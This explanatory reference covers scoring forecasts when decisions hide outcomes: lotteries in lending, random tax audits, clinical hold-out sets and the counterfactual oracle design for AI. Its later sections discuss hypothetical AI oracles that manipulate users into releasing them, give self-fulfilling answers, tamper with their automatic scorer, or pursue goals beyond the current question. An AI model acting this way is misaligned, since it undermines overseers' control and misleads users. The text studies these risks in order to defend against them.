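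This also gives forecasters a reason to study options that will probably lose. *Replication Markets* (2020) discusses markets in which people bet on whether scientific findings will hold up when someone repeats the study. Traders who can guess which studies will be repeated may ignore the rest, since bets on those will probably never pay. The proposed fix is to give every study some chance of being repeated and divide the payoffs by that chance.

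### Why every option needs some chance

Dividing by the probability is impossible when the probability is zero, and Chen and colleagues prove that no other payment rule can strictly reward honesty then. The earlier example of two experts who disagreed only about project B showed why, since B's outcome could never affect their pay. If B has even a one-in-a-thousand chance, that argument fails, because the experts then disagree about what a payment tied to B is worth. (In York and colleagues' lending scheme, the advisers' uncertainty about each other's reports does the work of the lottery.)

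A bank can meet this requirement by lending to everyone above its threshold and giving everyone below it some chance of a loan. It doesn't have to refuse anyone above the threshold at random, because a refusal has no repayment outcome to forecast.

Chen and colleagues also show that the large multipliers are unavoidable. If a payment rule varies smoothly with the forecast, it can make honesty strictly the best choice only if scores grow in inverse proportion to the chance of the action, so the worst-case payment grows without limit as that chance approaches zero.

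### What a 1 percent trial rate does to payments

Suppose the forecaster believes an applicant has a 10 percent chance of repaying and reports this honestly, and the bank's lottery gives the applicant a 1 percent chance of a loan.

| What happens | Chance | Her penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 99% | 0 |
| Loan, and he defaults | 0.9% | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |
| Loan, and he repays | 0.1% | 0.81 × 100 = 81 |

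Her average penalty is 0.09, the same as if the applicant were certain to get the loan. But the standard deviation is about 2.6 instead of 0.24, and once in a thousand such cases she owes 81. If one unit is worth $100, she then owes $8,100 even though her forecast was honest and only looked bad by chance.

In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) avoid such debts by having forecasters pay in advance. A trader buys a security that pays $100 if the applicant gets the loan and repays it, and nothing otherwise. If the applicant has a 1 percent chance of getting the loan by lottery, and the trader believes the chance of repayment is 10 percent, the security is worth 10 cents to her. She can't lose more than she paid for it, but she loses that money at least 99 times in 100, which a cautious person may dislike. The bank still owes $100 on every winning security.

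The earlier remedy for caution, rewarding the forecaster with chances of winning a prize, works badly here. Scores now range from −100 to 0, so the bank has to scale them down a hundredfold to turn them into probabilities. A lie that would have lowered her score by 0.04 lowers her chance of the prize by only 0.0004.

A decision-maker with a fixed budget can work out the smallest probability she can give any option. Chen and colleagues divide the most she could owe on an option, before that payment is divided by the option's probability, by her budget. If a company could owe up to $500 on any option before that adjustment and has $10,000, each option needs at least a 5 percent chance. The favourite can then have a 95 percent chance if there are two options, but only 55 percent if there are ten. With more than twenty options, no decision rule fits the budget. A higher trial rate leaves the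 average payment unchanged and lowers the largest possible payment, but it leads to more bad choices.

### Learning from loans below the threshold

Random trials are useful even when no forecaster has anything to gain by lying. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulates a new bank that needs 70 percent of its loans repaid. The bank knows applicants' credit scores, which run from 300 to 820, but not how likely people with each score are to repay. It starts with a cautious cutoff, collects repayment data, fits a model and then lends according to it. Starting cutoffs of 650 or more led to essentially useless lending rules, however much data the bank collected. Some lower cutoffs led to rules close to the best possible.

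Starting with a low cutoff isn't a general solution, because with any fixed cutoff the bank never sees whether some people would repay. Retraining may not help either, as with the bank that lent only to the smaller group. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that retraining doesn't help a bank that starts out too strict if its learning method changes decisions only when the records contain mistakes and its model makes none on the loans it grants.

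They propose a rule that gives every kind of applicant some chance of a loan. The bank then weights each loan by one divided by the applicant's chance of getting it, as Chen and colleagues do with scores. The estimates are right on average, but a few unusual borrowers can distort them badly when that chance is small.

A lottery would also solve the problem of the defendants who brought relatives to court, which reweighting could not. It would choose which jailed defendants to release without regard to anything the judge saw, so those released would be representative of the rest.

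Kilbertus and colleagues point out that the rule need not be random, and that accepting every hundredth applicant, say, would also work. Such a schedule is enough for learning, but it won't keep a forecaster honest if she knows it, since she can tell the truth about every hundredth applicant and lie about the others.

### Why early loans are worth some losses

A loan to a doubtful applicant loses money on average, but the bank learns from the outcome and can use that information to decide on similar applicants. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out when the information is worth the loss for a lender facing a stream of applicants it can't tell apart.

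Suppose the lender gains $300 on a loan that is repaid and loses $700 on a default, so it needs a 70 percent repayment rate to break even. It has records of only three past loans to a new group, two of them repaid. Its best estimate of the repayment rate is therefore 67 percent, and it expects to lose $33 on the next loan. But there is a two-thirds chance that the borrower repays, which would raise the estimate to 75 percent and the expected profit on each further loan to $50. With 100 more applicants on the way, that chance is worth about $3,300, since the lender can stop lending to the group if the borrower defaults.

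Now suppose the lender has made 300 loans to this group and 200 were repaid. The estimate is still 67 percent, but it would take 34 repayments in a row to raise it above 70 percent. With 100 applicants to come, the lender should therefore stop lending to the group now.

The best acceptance threshold therefore starts lenient and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate, until it reaches the break-even rate. Wei proves this for a lender that values money now more than money later. In *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021), Wei extends the policy to lenders that can tell applicants apart. If the number of applicant types is limited, the lender uses a separate threshold for each type.

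This policy does not randomize. At each point the lender either accepts the next applicant or stops for good, because once it stops lending it learns nothing that could change its mind. An unlucky run of early defaults can therefore lead it to abandon a group that would have repaid, even though the policy is the most profitable one available. Wei finds that a lender that cares only about its average profit over an endless future should instead always keep some chance of accepting, since the cost of any finite number of trial loans does not affect that average.

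So a lender's profit may not justify testing everyone forever, even though keeping a forecaster strictly honest requires it. Once Wei's lender stops testing a group, a forecaster can say anything about that group without being scored.

### Random loans and random tax audits

Few lenders have approved applications at random and let researchers see the results. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) know of only one earlier group of credit researchers with similar data. Their paper, *Fighting Sampling Bias*, studies small loans in Spain by Monedo, an online lender that approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these loans, 66 percent went bad, meaning that the borrower fell at least three months behind, compared with 39 percent of the 39,579 loans approved in the usual way.

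The paper doesn't report what this cost in money, but about 1,300 of the random loans went bad. About 770 would have if Monedo had made the same number of loans in the usual way.

The random loans also allow a rough estimate of the wrong rejections, the bottom row of the table that opened this reference. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's historical acceptance rate at 20 to 40 percent. If loans to the applicants it would have accepted anyway went bad at the usual rate of 39 percent, then 73 to 84 percent of the other loans did, so 16 to 27 percent of the people Monedo normally refused would have repaid. Refusing the whole group may still have been sensible, since most of the loans would have gone bad.

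The main benefit of the random loans was a fair test of Monedo's models and of the methods for handling missing outcomes. A model trained on accepted applicants had an AUC of about 0.80 on the random loans. Estimates of this AUC based only on accepted applicants were off by about 0.12, and reweighting those applicants did not reduce the error. A method that filled in rejected applicants' outcomes using prior estimates of their risk was off by only 0.01. *Fighting Sampling Bias* estimates that using this method to set acceptance rates would raise profits by about 8 percent.

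Training was harder to improve. Only four of nine methods for correcting the training data ranked better overall than ignoring the rejected applicants. The worst method was to record every rejected applicant as a bad risk, which cut the AUC to 0.67. The best method raised it to 0.82. Without the random loans, a lender could not have compared these methods reliably.

The US Internal Revenue Service has done something similar on a larger scale. When a model predicts that a tax return is honest, nobody audits it, so a mistaken prediction stays hidden. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes a programme that picks about 15,000 returns a year at random from groups defined by income and tax credits. Auditors check each one almost line by line.

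The IRS uses the results of its random audits to discover new kinds of evasion and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, which it put at $441 billion a year. It also trains one of its main risk models on these audits alone, leaving out the much narrower audits of returns that already looked suspicious. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers and pass over people who are known to underpay. The number of audits has been falling, and there is pressure to cut it further.

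Henderson and colleagues used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and measure unpaid tax. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment raised a lot of revenue but gave badly biased estimates of total unpaid tax. Adding even a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias but was not guaranteed to eliminate it. They propose giving riskier returns a higher chance of an audit while leaving every return some chance, then weighting each result by one divided by that return's chance of being audited. This raised comparable revenue and guaranteed an unbiased estimate, though a noisier one.

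### Whether it is right to decide by lottery

Deciding at random who gets a loan costs money, and deciding at random about a prisoner or a patient may be wrong. Kilbertus and colleagues consider it unethical to release defendants by coin flip, as a fully random rule would require. They favour rules that give everyone some chance of a favourable decision, but add that society may not accept every such rule, especially in criminal justice.

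A court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only by releasing him, so the experiment requires releasing some defendants at random but never jailing anyone at random. Similarly, a lender can learn whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a rule that accepts everyone the model predicts will repay and randomises only among the rest. The people selected at random usually get something they asked for.

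People chosen at random may still be worse off. A borrower who defaults damages her credit record, as Wei notes, and a released defendant might hurt someone who never agreed to take part. The objection is stronger in medicine, where continuing life support at random for patients with very bad signs could leave some of them alive in a state they would have refused. Hospitals that rarely withdraw treatment provide some of the same evidence without randomizing treatment.

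A common compromise is to randomise only in borderline cases, which greatly reduces the expected loss. If a bank breaks even at a 0.6 chance of repayment, a loan to an applicant with a 0.55 chance loses an eighth as much on average as a loan to one with a 0.2 chance. Randomising borderline cases is also easier to defend, because nobody can say with confidence that the person should have been treated differently.

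A lottery limited to borderline cases leaves the most confident rejections untested. Suppose a bank lends to everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above 0.6, runs a lottery between 0.5 and 0.6, and refuses everyone below 0.5. If the model wrongly rates a whole group at 0.3, the lottery will never reveal the error. A forecaster who wants to avoid a test can also report 0.49.

The bank can fix the second problem by changing two payments. For each loan it makes, it pays 2ry − r² divided by the chance of making that loan. For any report below 0.5, it pays 0.25, the square of the lottery's lower limit. Honest reporting is then optimal again, although the forecaster has no strict reason to be exact when her estimate is below 0.5. No payment can fix the first problem, because an honest forecaster may share the model's mistake.

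A lender can also save money by making trial loans to the rejected applicants whose outcomes should improve its model the most. *Active Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2021) compares ways of picking them. In preliminary results, choosing applicants on whom several models disagreed did best on both accuracy and profit. The lender would still want some random loans for evaluation, since applicants chosen because they are hard to predict don't represent everyone it refuses.

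### Keeping the promise

The lottery only works if forecasters believe the decision-maker will follow it. Once they have reported, she has the information she wanted, and only her promise stops her from taking the best option. If they expect her to break it, they expect the losing options to have no chance, and they again have a reason to lie. Chen and colleagues call hiring the slower developer "simply not credible behavior". *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014) adds that honest forecasts can help a decision-maker understand her choice only if she doesn't always act on them.

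Wang and Pfeiffer point out that forecasters don't need to know the exact probabilities, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen and that the payments will match that chance. A decision-maker could earn that trust by having someone else make the random draw or by signing a contract.

A promise to choose at random is easier to trust when it covers many decisions. A bank that refuses 10,000 applicants but promises each a 1 percent chance of a loan anyway should make about 100 loans by lottery, so an auditor would soon notice if there were none. If a manager promises the weaker of two candidates a 1 percent chance and then hires the stronger one, no one can tell whether she held the draw, because an honest draw would almost always give the same result.

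The promise is also easier to keep when testing an unpromising option is useful in itself. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2025), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists bet on whether 41 published experiments would replicate. The traders knew beforehand that the researchers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 chosen at random. If those 2 came from the 17 in between, each of the 17 had about a 12 percent chance of being chosen, and dividing by that chance would multiply the scores on the chosen studies by 8.5. The researchers gave up little by testing random studies, far less than a company might by launching a random product.

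### Scoring forecasts of something else

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes a way to avoid the lottery. Suppose a company is choosing between two product lines and has a private signal about one of them, such as the result of a small customer survey. It asks experts to forecast the signal instead of the line's success, and scores them when it reveals the signal. The company can then launch whichever line looks better, because its choice doesn't affect what the experts earn.

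In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the signal is favourable two-thirds of the time if the product would succeed and one-third of the time if it would fail. An expert who gives the product a 0.8 chance of success should therefore forecast a favourable signal with probability

0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

The company can work backwards from 0.6 to 0.8. The experts don't know which product the signal concerns, so they forecast a signal for both.

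An indirect test gives the expert a weaker incentive to report honestly. Understating the product's chance of success by 0.1 moves the forecast of the signal by only 0.033, which raises the expert's expected squared error by about 0.001 instead of 0.01. To make up for this, the company would have to pay nine times as much per unit of score, which is still far below the hundredfold multiplier of a 1 percent lottery.

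A company without a signal of its own can get one from people. It can give one adviser a share of the profit in return for her signal, then score everyone else's forecasts of that signal. Or it can ask two people for their signals and reward them for agreeing, but penalize them if they agree so often across many tasks that they must be ignoring what they saw. Either way, the people who supply the signals must not collude with the forecasters.

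Wang and Pfeiffer tested the first version with simulated experts that learned by trial and error. After about 5 million rounds, the simulated company chose as well as a statistician who could see everyone's information. They haven't tested it on people, who would have to understand how the signal relates to success.

The signal also has to be a good stand-in for actual sales. If customers in the survey praise a product they would never buy, an expert who knows this gets the best score by forecasting the praise. The method deals only with the forecasters' incentives. The company still never learns how the rejected product would have sold, so scoring forecasts against the signal may not reveal a mistake they all share.

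## Scoring only the predictions that nobody reads

A lottery stops a forecaster from avoiding tests by making the bank's decision random. Another way is to randomize whether anyone sees the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for an *oracle*, an AI system that can only answer questions. They call this design the counterfactual oracle.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also worry about answers that make themselves true. People who trust an oracle act on its answers, so an oracle rewarded for accuracy could gain by predicting a company's bankruptcy if the prediction would scare off the company's investors. A very capable oracle might even persuade its users to give it more freedom. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would get the oracle released and release would bring it the highest possible reward.

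### How the design works

Suppose a user asks what profit a company will make next year.

1. The oracle produces an answer, o.
2. A random device decides whether an erasure event happens. Usually it doesn't.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then does the user read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the actual profit F, and rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule S(F, o).

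Let I_E be 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is then I_E × S(F, o). To find the best answer, let ε be the chance of an erasure, and let m and v be the mean and variance of the profit when nobody reads the answer. With the squared-error score −(F − o)², the oracle's expected reward is

ε × [−v − (o − m)²].

The answer can't change ε, because the random device doesn't depend on it. It can't change m or v either, because they describe cases in which nobody reads the answer. Only (o − m)² depends on the answer, so the best answer is m, the expected profit given that nobody reads the prediction. An answer that frightened investors or got the oracle released wouldn't increase the oracle's reward, which is settled before anyone reads the answer.

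A random device determines whether an answer is scored, so adding a constant k to the score raises the expected reward by εk for every answer and does no harm. At the bank, the constant did harm because the forecaster's report determined whether she received it. Because the random device works independently of the answer, the payoff for answers that people read can also be any fixed amount, including zero. The lottery required dividing the scores by the chance of a test, but that isn't necessary here.

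Armstrong and O'Rourke build their scores from a general formula, and one case of it is 2Fo − o², the rule that repaired the bank's payments. This rule differs from squared error only by the term F². When nobody reads the oracle's answer, the oracle can't influence F², so either rule works.

The difference matters if the oracle chooses which event to predict. Suppose a user asks who is most likely to win an election, and with what probability. The three candidates have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Under squared error, the oracle expects a penalty of 0.25 if it names the favourite and 0.16 if it names the weakest candidate, whose defeat is easier to predict. Under 2Fo − o², where F is 1 if the named candidate wins and 0 otherwise, it expects a reward of 0.25 for naming the favourite and 0.04 for naming the weakest.

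### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When investors and customers did see it, the prediction partly fulfilled itself, and the profit was

0.7 × (profit if nobody had seen the prediction) + 0.6 × prediction.

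If a company would have made 6 and the network predicted 6, the company made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

The network learned only from erasure events. Its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on the ones people read. According to the formula, if a network has learned the unread profits perfectly, each prediction that people read is too low by 30 percent of the unread profit. If users ask about each company equally often, the average squared error on read predictions is about 19.

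A network trained on the read predictions could have removed this error. For the company with an unread profit of 6, it would have learned to predict 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But that prediction is accurate only because publishing it raises the profit from 6 to 10.5.

The experiment illustrates well which question the design answers, but it is weak evidence that the design prevents manipulation. The network learned by ordinary supervised training, which doesn't reward a prediction for changing the outcome. These companies' profits can also be observed whether or not anyone reads the prediction, unlike the outcome of a rejected loan or a cancelled product.

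### What happens to the loan when nobody reads the forecast

Even when a prediction is hidden, its outcome can go unobserved. Suppose the bank asks the oracle whether an applicant would repay a loan, and an erasure hides the answer. If the bank refuses anyone it has no advice about, she gets no loan and the automatic system has nothing to score. The oracle then gets the same reward whatever it answers, so it has no reason to mislead the bank, but also no reason to be accurate.

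Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when an erasure happens.

The bank's default (what it does without an answer) therefore determines what the oracle learns to predict. The table compares three defaults for an applicant with a 0.7 chance of repaying. It also includes a patient with a fast-growing tumour, whose chance of surviving, as in the earlier example, is 0.4 with radiotherapy and 0.2 without.

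| Default when nobody reads the answer | Best answer to "Will she repay?" | Best answer to "Will he survive?" |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the loan or treatment | None, because there is nothing to score | 0.2, his chance without treatment |
| Give the loan or treatment | 0.7, her chance if she gets a loan | 0.4, his chance with treatment |
| Flip a coin | 0.7, learned from half as many outcomes | 0.3, his chance if a coin decides |

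Lending by default answers the bank's question directly. Flipping a coin also answers it, but more slowly, because half of the erased cases still have no outcome. The automatic system must leave those cases unscored. If it recorded each refusal as a failure to repay, the best-scoring prediction would fall to 0.35, the chance that the applicant gets a loan and repays it. If refusal were the default, the same mistake would make zero the best-scoring prediction for every applicant.

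The coin is more useful for the patient, because he lives or dies either way. The answer of 0.3 doesn't help a doctor who has to choose, but she could ask for his chances with and without treatment. The automatic system would score whichever answer matched the coin, and the oracle would do best by reporting 0.4 and 0.2.

Many banks would use a fourth default and let a loan officer decide. The oracle would then learn how often applicants repay when an officer has chosen them. If officers notice things that aren't in the files, training on these applicants has the same fault as training on the defendants whom judges released.

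Lending by default when the answer is hidden amounts to a random trial. If 10,000 people apply and 1 percent of answers stay hidden, the bank makes 100 loans without advice. If it would normally have refused 40 of those applicants, it makes 40 loans it didn't want, as many as a 1 percent lottery among rejected applicants would produce. The lottery makes better use of the data, though, because it also scores the forecaster on the ordinary loans, whereas the oracle gets no reward for the 5,940 loans made after someone read its answer.

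Erased cases can also help a bank check a human forecaster. Suppose she gives each of 100 applicants a 0.5 chance of repaying, the bank lends to all of them without looking at her reports, and 70 repay. Her reports were too low, but she may have been mistaken rather than strategic. To test this, the bank could tell her in advance, for a random half of applicants, that nobody will read her report. If she rates similar applicants higher when she knows this, she has probably been adjusting her other reports to influence the decision.

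### Patients without a risk score

The closest practical proposal comes from medicine. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (2022), Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues consider a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin reduces the risk but has slight risks of its own, so doctors prescribe it to women with high scores. If researchers later refit the score to every patient's outcome, the new score will be too low for high-risk women, because many of them took aspirin.

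Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues would instead withhold the score from a random group of women, called a *hold-out set*, and refit it using only that group. Doctors would treat these women as if the score didn't exist. This needs no special default, because doctors can observe whether each woman develops pre-eclampsia. But the refitted score estimates a woman's risk under usual care, including any aspirin her doctor prescribes without the score, rather than her risk without aspirin.

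Women in the hold-out set may miss treatment that would have helped them, but if the set is too small, the score is less accurate for everyone else. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the total harm from these two problems need only grow in proportion to the number of patients raised to the power of two-thirds. With eight times as many patients, the total harm would be about four times as large, so the harm per patient would halve. The researchers argue that it can be unethical not to use a hold-out set, since the alternatives leave the score inaccurate for the whole population.

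*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) is more cautious, arguing that a better average result may not justify withholding scores, particularly without informed consent. But it accepts that a hold-out set may be the only workable way to update a score when nobody has recorded which treatments the score prompted.

### Keeping the answer out of the outcome

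The case for the counterfactual oracle depends on three conditions. The answer must not affect whether an erasure happens or whether anyone observes the outcome. The automatic scorer must be secure. And the oracle's goal must not extend beyond the current question.

An ordinary manager could easily break the first condition by glancing at each answer before the erasure and cancelling the erasure if the answer looks important. The oracle can then influence its chance of being scored. The same happens if she cancels a default loan after hearing that the hidden answer was low.

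Even when only unread predictions are scored, a prediction can still influence the scored outcome if the user responds to an erasure by asking again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle's best answer would then be the expected outcome given that people read the second oracle's answer, which may influence them just as much. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, think users would probably ask a second oracle anyway, perhaps in different words, because they want to know the answer.

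In the comments on Armstrong's post *Oracle paper*, someone suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers will stay hidden too. Armstrong replied that if a user asks n times, the chance that every answer is erased is εⁿ, where ε is the erasure rate. For three attempts at a 1 percent rate, that is one in a million. A user whose answers had all been erased would probably be very frustrated, and the oracle would be predicting what happens in that strange situation. Armstrong preferred to make erasures rarer and forbid repeated questions.

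### Several oracles at once

Rubi and Johannes describe how the problem can arise even if nobody asks twice. Two AI companies each have a counterfactual oracle, and both ask about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle predicts the price as if nobody will read its own answer, but people do read the other oracle's answer.

Suppose the formula from the 26-company experiment applies, and both oracles start by predicting 6 for the company with an unread profit of 6. When an erasure hides the first oracle's answer, investors still read the second's, so the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 and the first oracle learns to predict 7.8. The second oracle then learns to predict 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. Even if neither oracle tries to influence anyone, they keep correcting in this way until both predictions approach 10.5, the self-fulfilling answer that the design was meant to avoid.

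The two companies could prevent it by using the same random draw, so that both answers stay hidden together. Competitors might not agree to that, and they would also have to include any other forecaster whom investors follow. A bank has more control, because if it makes the loan automatically whenever an erasure happens, another lender's credit score can't change its decision.

### Trusting the automatic scorer

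A critic in an online discussion argued that the design only moves the problem from people to the automatic scorer. If people are too easy to manipulate, the scorer has to be harder to manipulate than they are, and nobody is allowed to look at the hidden answers to check whether any of them has tampered with the scorer.

The usual reply is that the scorer can be very simple. It can record the outcome from a source chosen in advance and measure how far off the answer was. For a loan, that takes one subtraction and one multiplication, and an answer limited to a number between 0 and 1 leaves little room for an attack. The reply is less convincing for long written answers, which need a more complicated scorer. Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict the design to questions that people can specify carefully and fully enough for an automatic system to score.

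### Goals that reach past the current question

Another commenter on Armstrong's post imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same manipulative message. Eventually an answer isn't erased, the user reads it and releases the oracle, and the oracle collects a large reward. Armstrong answered that the reward covers only one question and the episode ends before the user reads anything. When the commenter asked whether this just assumed that the AI would behave well, Armstrong replied that the designers choose the reward and can train the oracle one question at a time.

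That determines what training rewards, but the trained system may pursue something else. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle aiming for high total accuracy over its lifetime could perform just as well in training as one aiming only to answer the current question. Once in use, it might give a worse answer now to bring about easier questions later. A bank's oracle could do this through the 99 percent of answers that people read, for example by steering the bank towards customers who are easy to predict.

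Rubi and Johannes think it is plausible that training produces a system that optimizes only for the current question, but they know of no way to guarantee or test this. They add that even such a system could cause trouble if it treated its own answer as evidence of what its copies will say. It might then accept a lower score on one question because doing so suggests that its copies are cooperating too.

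### Learning from a few hidden answers

Every erasure costs the user an answer, so users will want erasures to be rare. But the oracle learns only from those cases. With 10,000 applicants, an erasure rate of 1 percent and lending as the default, the bank sees 100 scored outcomes. If about 70 percent of borrowers repay, the standard error of that rate is 4.6 percentage points, and it is larger for any smaller group of applicants. The bank also has to wait for the loans to run their course. (How the training program treats the unscored answers affects the noise too, as the earlier comparison of zero rewards and skipped updates showed.)

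It would help to train the oracle on past records first, then use the erasures to keep it up to date. Dai describes the whole design as supervised learning in which a random draw selects the training cases. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* presents a similar idea, in which people label a random subset of cases chosen only after the system has made its decisions. If the system can't predict which cases will be chosen, it can't behave well only when someone is going to check, a protection that past records lack.

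Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking several questions at once and adding up the scores if an erasure happens. This produces more data from each erasure, but a bank that asks about 50 applicants together must be ready to lend to all 50 without advice.

Slow learning might also be dangerous, because the oracle gives nearly random answers before it has learned much, and people read most of them. One critic worried that one of these answers might happen to persuade people to release the oracle. Others replied that this is extremely unlikely, because nothing in the training favours such answers.

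### Answers that go wrong once people read them

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer "describes the wrong world" once she reads it. For example, an investor who reads that a company will make 6 is misinformed, because the company will make 7.8 now that she has read it.

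How serious this is depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose a patient has a 50 percent risk of a blood clot without treatment and 10 percent with it, and doctors treat more intensively when the predicted risk is higher. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that a prediction of about 30 percent might then come true, because it would lead to milder treatment. But the doctor needs to know that the untreated risk is 50 percent, even though telling her makes that prediction false. In other cases the reader needs only a ranking. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that some questions keep the same best answer after people read it. In their experiment, publishing the unread predictions for all 26 companies would raise every profit by 30 percent, so the same company would still be the most profitable.

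The objection hardly affects the loan example if the bank lends by default. Whether a borrower repays shouldn't depend on whether a bank employee read the prediction, unless the bank uses it to set the interest rate or the size of the loan.

When the reader does want to know what will happen after she reads the answer, there may be several answers that would each come true if announced. In Heitzig's example, investors read an oracle's forecast for a start-up, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all come true, so an oracle that chose one would be choosing the company's future. Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a range set by a mathematical rule, which leaves it no choice. In simple cases, one end of the range is the outcome if the oracle gives no answer. The other end is the self-fulfilling answer reached by starting from that outcome and repeatedly updating the forecast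 to account for its own effect. For the company whose profit would be 6 if nobody read a forecast, the range is 6 to 10.5.

Heitzig's range also depends on the default. Suppose the oracle must predict whether the bank will receive repayment from an applicant who would repay with probability 0.7. If the bank refuses her when it has no answer, the range starts at zero. Announcing zero also gets her refused, so the whole range is zero. If the bank lends by default, the answer is 0.7. To calculate a range, the oracle must also predict reactions to answers it never gives, and Heitzig lists how to estimate them as an open question.

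### Erasing the answer only inside a model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes a version in which real users always get their answer. The system learns a model of the world, then makes one change to it so that the people in the model always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that would best predict events in the altered model and shows it to the real user.

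This avoids losing answers to real erasures, but the system has to predict how people behave when they see a blank screen, and its records contain no such cases. Holtman describes Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures as a kind of exploration that solves this problem. As a possible substitute, Holtman suggests using earlier occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since they would learn as little about the current question from that answer as from a blank screen.

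For a bank, that substitute might show what a manager does without advice, but it wouldn't show whether the people she refuses would have repaid. The designer could change the model again so that the manager always lends, but the system would still have to estimate repayment for a kind of applicant who has never had a loan. Holtman's version also has the second-oracle problem, because people in the model may consult another oracle when their screen is blank.

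### The Scientist AI

No one appears to have published a test of random erasures on a modern AI system in 2025 or 2026, but the idea influences the Scientist AI, a system under development at the research organisation LawZero. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) cite Armstrong and O'Rourke's work as a source for their way of handling predictions that change what they predict. During training, they would ask it how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular answer, and repeat the question for different answers. They say getting accurate responses to such questions remains an open problem.

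*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the theory in more detail. Its predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and the consequences of its answers can't reward or penalise it during that training. It can still predict the effects of releasing an answer. A separate program decides which answers to release, and if there are several that would each come true because it was released, the program chooses between them by rules that people can inspect. The paper offers mathematical arguments but no trained system. Its guarantee covers a single predictor, and it leaves several interacting predictors to future work.

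This design removes the reward for avoiding a test, and it doesn't require hiding any answers. But it doesn't supply missing outcomes. Bengio and colleagues allow the results of released answers to enter the records for a later round of training, but a bank's refusals would produce no results to add.
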